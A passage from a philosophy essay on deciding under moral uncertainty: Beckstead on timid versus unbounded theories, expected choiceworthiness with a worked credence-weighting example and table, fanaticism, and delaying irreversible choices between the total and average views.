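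Beckstead compares such repairs to patches in software. A programmer who doesn't understand why a program fails may fix one case and cause errors elsewhere. A program is also more likely to fail on extreme inputs and in untested uses. He thinks moral theories about vast or infinite values have both problems.

He nevertheless recommends using a timid theory when finite and infinite values conflict, and a theory without limits when all the values are finite. He acknowledges that these theories are inconsistent with each other. Physicists used Niels Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom for more than a decade because they had nothing better, and mathematicians kept using set theory after finding contradictions in it. But physicists can use experiments to find out where a model stops working, while in ethics we have to rely on our sense of which results are absurd.

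### Spreading credence over several principles

Instead of choosing one curve, statisticians sometimes average the predictions of several models, giving more weight to the more probable ones. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a similar approach to decisions. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option. By default, we should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

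expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence in theory i) × (choiceworthiness according to theory i).

Weighing theories by our credence in them requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the decision. Suppose we have 5% credence in theory A and 95% in theory B, and must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 0.3% chance of saving a million. On A the gamble is better, by 3,000 to 1,000, and on B the certain rescue is better, by 169 to 86. These figures assume that saving one life is worth the same on both theories, and weighting them by credence favors the gamble, by about 232 to 211. If we assume instead that saving 1,000 lives is worth the same on both, the certain rescue is better.

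| Unit shared by A and B | Gamble's advantage on A, times 5% | Certain rescue's advantage on B, times 95% | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving one life | 100 | 79 | Gamble |
| Saving 1,000 lives | 0.10 | 0.47 | Certain rescue |

Neither A nor B determines which unit to use. MacAskill and his coauthors recognize that some theories can't be compared in this way, and that others rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. They defend different methods for cases where the expectation isn't well defined. Ngo finds some methods for putting theories on a common scale so abstract that he feels almost no moral force from them.

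Averaging can also bring fanaticism back. With one life as the shared unit, saving 10¹⁵ people is worth 10¹⁵ on A and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ on B. Even with only 0.1% credence, A would contribute about seven times as much to the average as B. Beckstead points out that anyone who has some credence in a fanatical theory and maximizes expected value across theories will make fanatical decisions.

A commenter on Alexander's essay suggests a more cautious rule. We first scale the theories so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases. We then find each option's lowest expected score on any theory, and choose the option for which that score is highest. This prevents one theory's huge numbers from dominating the decision. But the rule doesn't weight theories by their credibility, so including one absurd theory could rule out an option that scores very well on all the others.

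### Asking about the cases that divide the candidates

We could also collect more judgments where the candidates disagree most. On the logarithmic scale, A and B are six times as far apart at a million lives as at ten. If errors were independent and typically equally large at both sizes, one judgment about a million lives would distinguish A from B as well as 36 (six squared) judgments about ten lives. If the errors at a million were six times as large, this advantage would disappear. The kidney-stone study suggests that judgments about large numbers can be almost useless here, since its participants barely responded to a ten-fold difference.

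It may be better to look for ordinary cases where the candidate principles disagree. Suppose a couple could have a child who would be happy, but slightly less happy than the average person, without affecting anyone else. The birth would be an improvement on the total view but a loss on the average view. We can judge this case without imagining trillions of people. Zuber and colleagues describe a similar approach, which gives practically relevant cases more weight than cases that could never arise. A judgment in favor of having the child would count against the average view, but would be little evidence that two trillion drab lives are better than ten billion excellent ones.

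### Avoiding irreversible choices

When the candidate principles recommend very different actions, we can try to postpone choices that we couldn't undo. Beckstead's advice about infinite value has a similar effect. He would generally assume that the best way to pursue it is to do whatever most empowers future generations, since they will be better placed to achieve it if anyone can. Another commenter on Alexander's essay would keep the world within the range where our moral rules work and extend that range gradually.

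However, the principles differ on how much is lost by waiting. Suppose people could settle another planet now or in a hundred years. On the total view, waiting loses all the good lives settlers would have lived in the meantime, but on the average view, it loses nothing if those lives would have been about as good as everyone else's. Deciding how long to wait would therefore already require some view about which theory is right. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since people in danger may die while we think.

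Postponing a decision is most useful when we can expect to learn something in the meantime. Someone who wants to know what they would endorse on reflection can use the time to reflect. It is less clear that another century of moral judgments would bring us closer to moral truth, because people might keep making the same mistakes.

Leaving choices to later generations also means accepting that they may act on values we would reject. Ngo notes that we should be glad past generations couldn't impose their values on us, but that the future will probably disgust us, as the present would disgust our ancestors. He doubts there is a clear line between moral progress and arbitrary changes in values.
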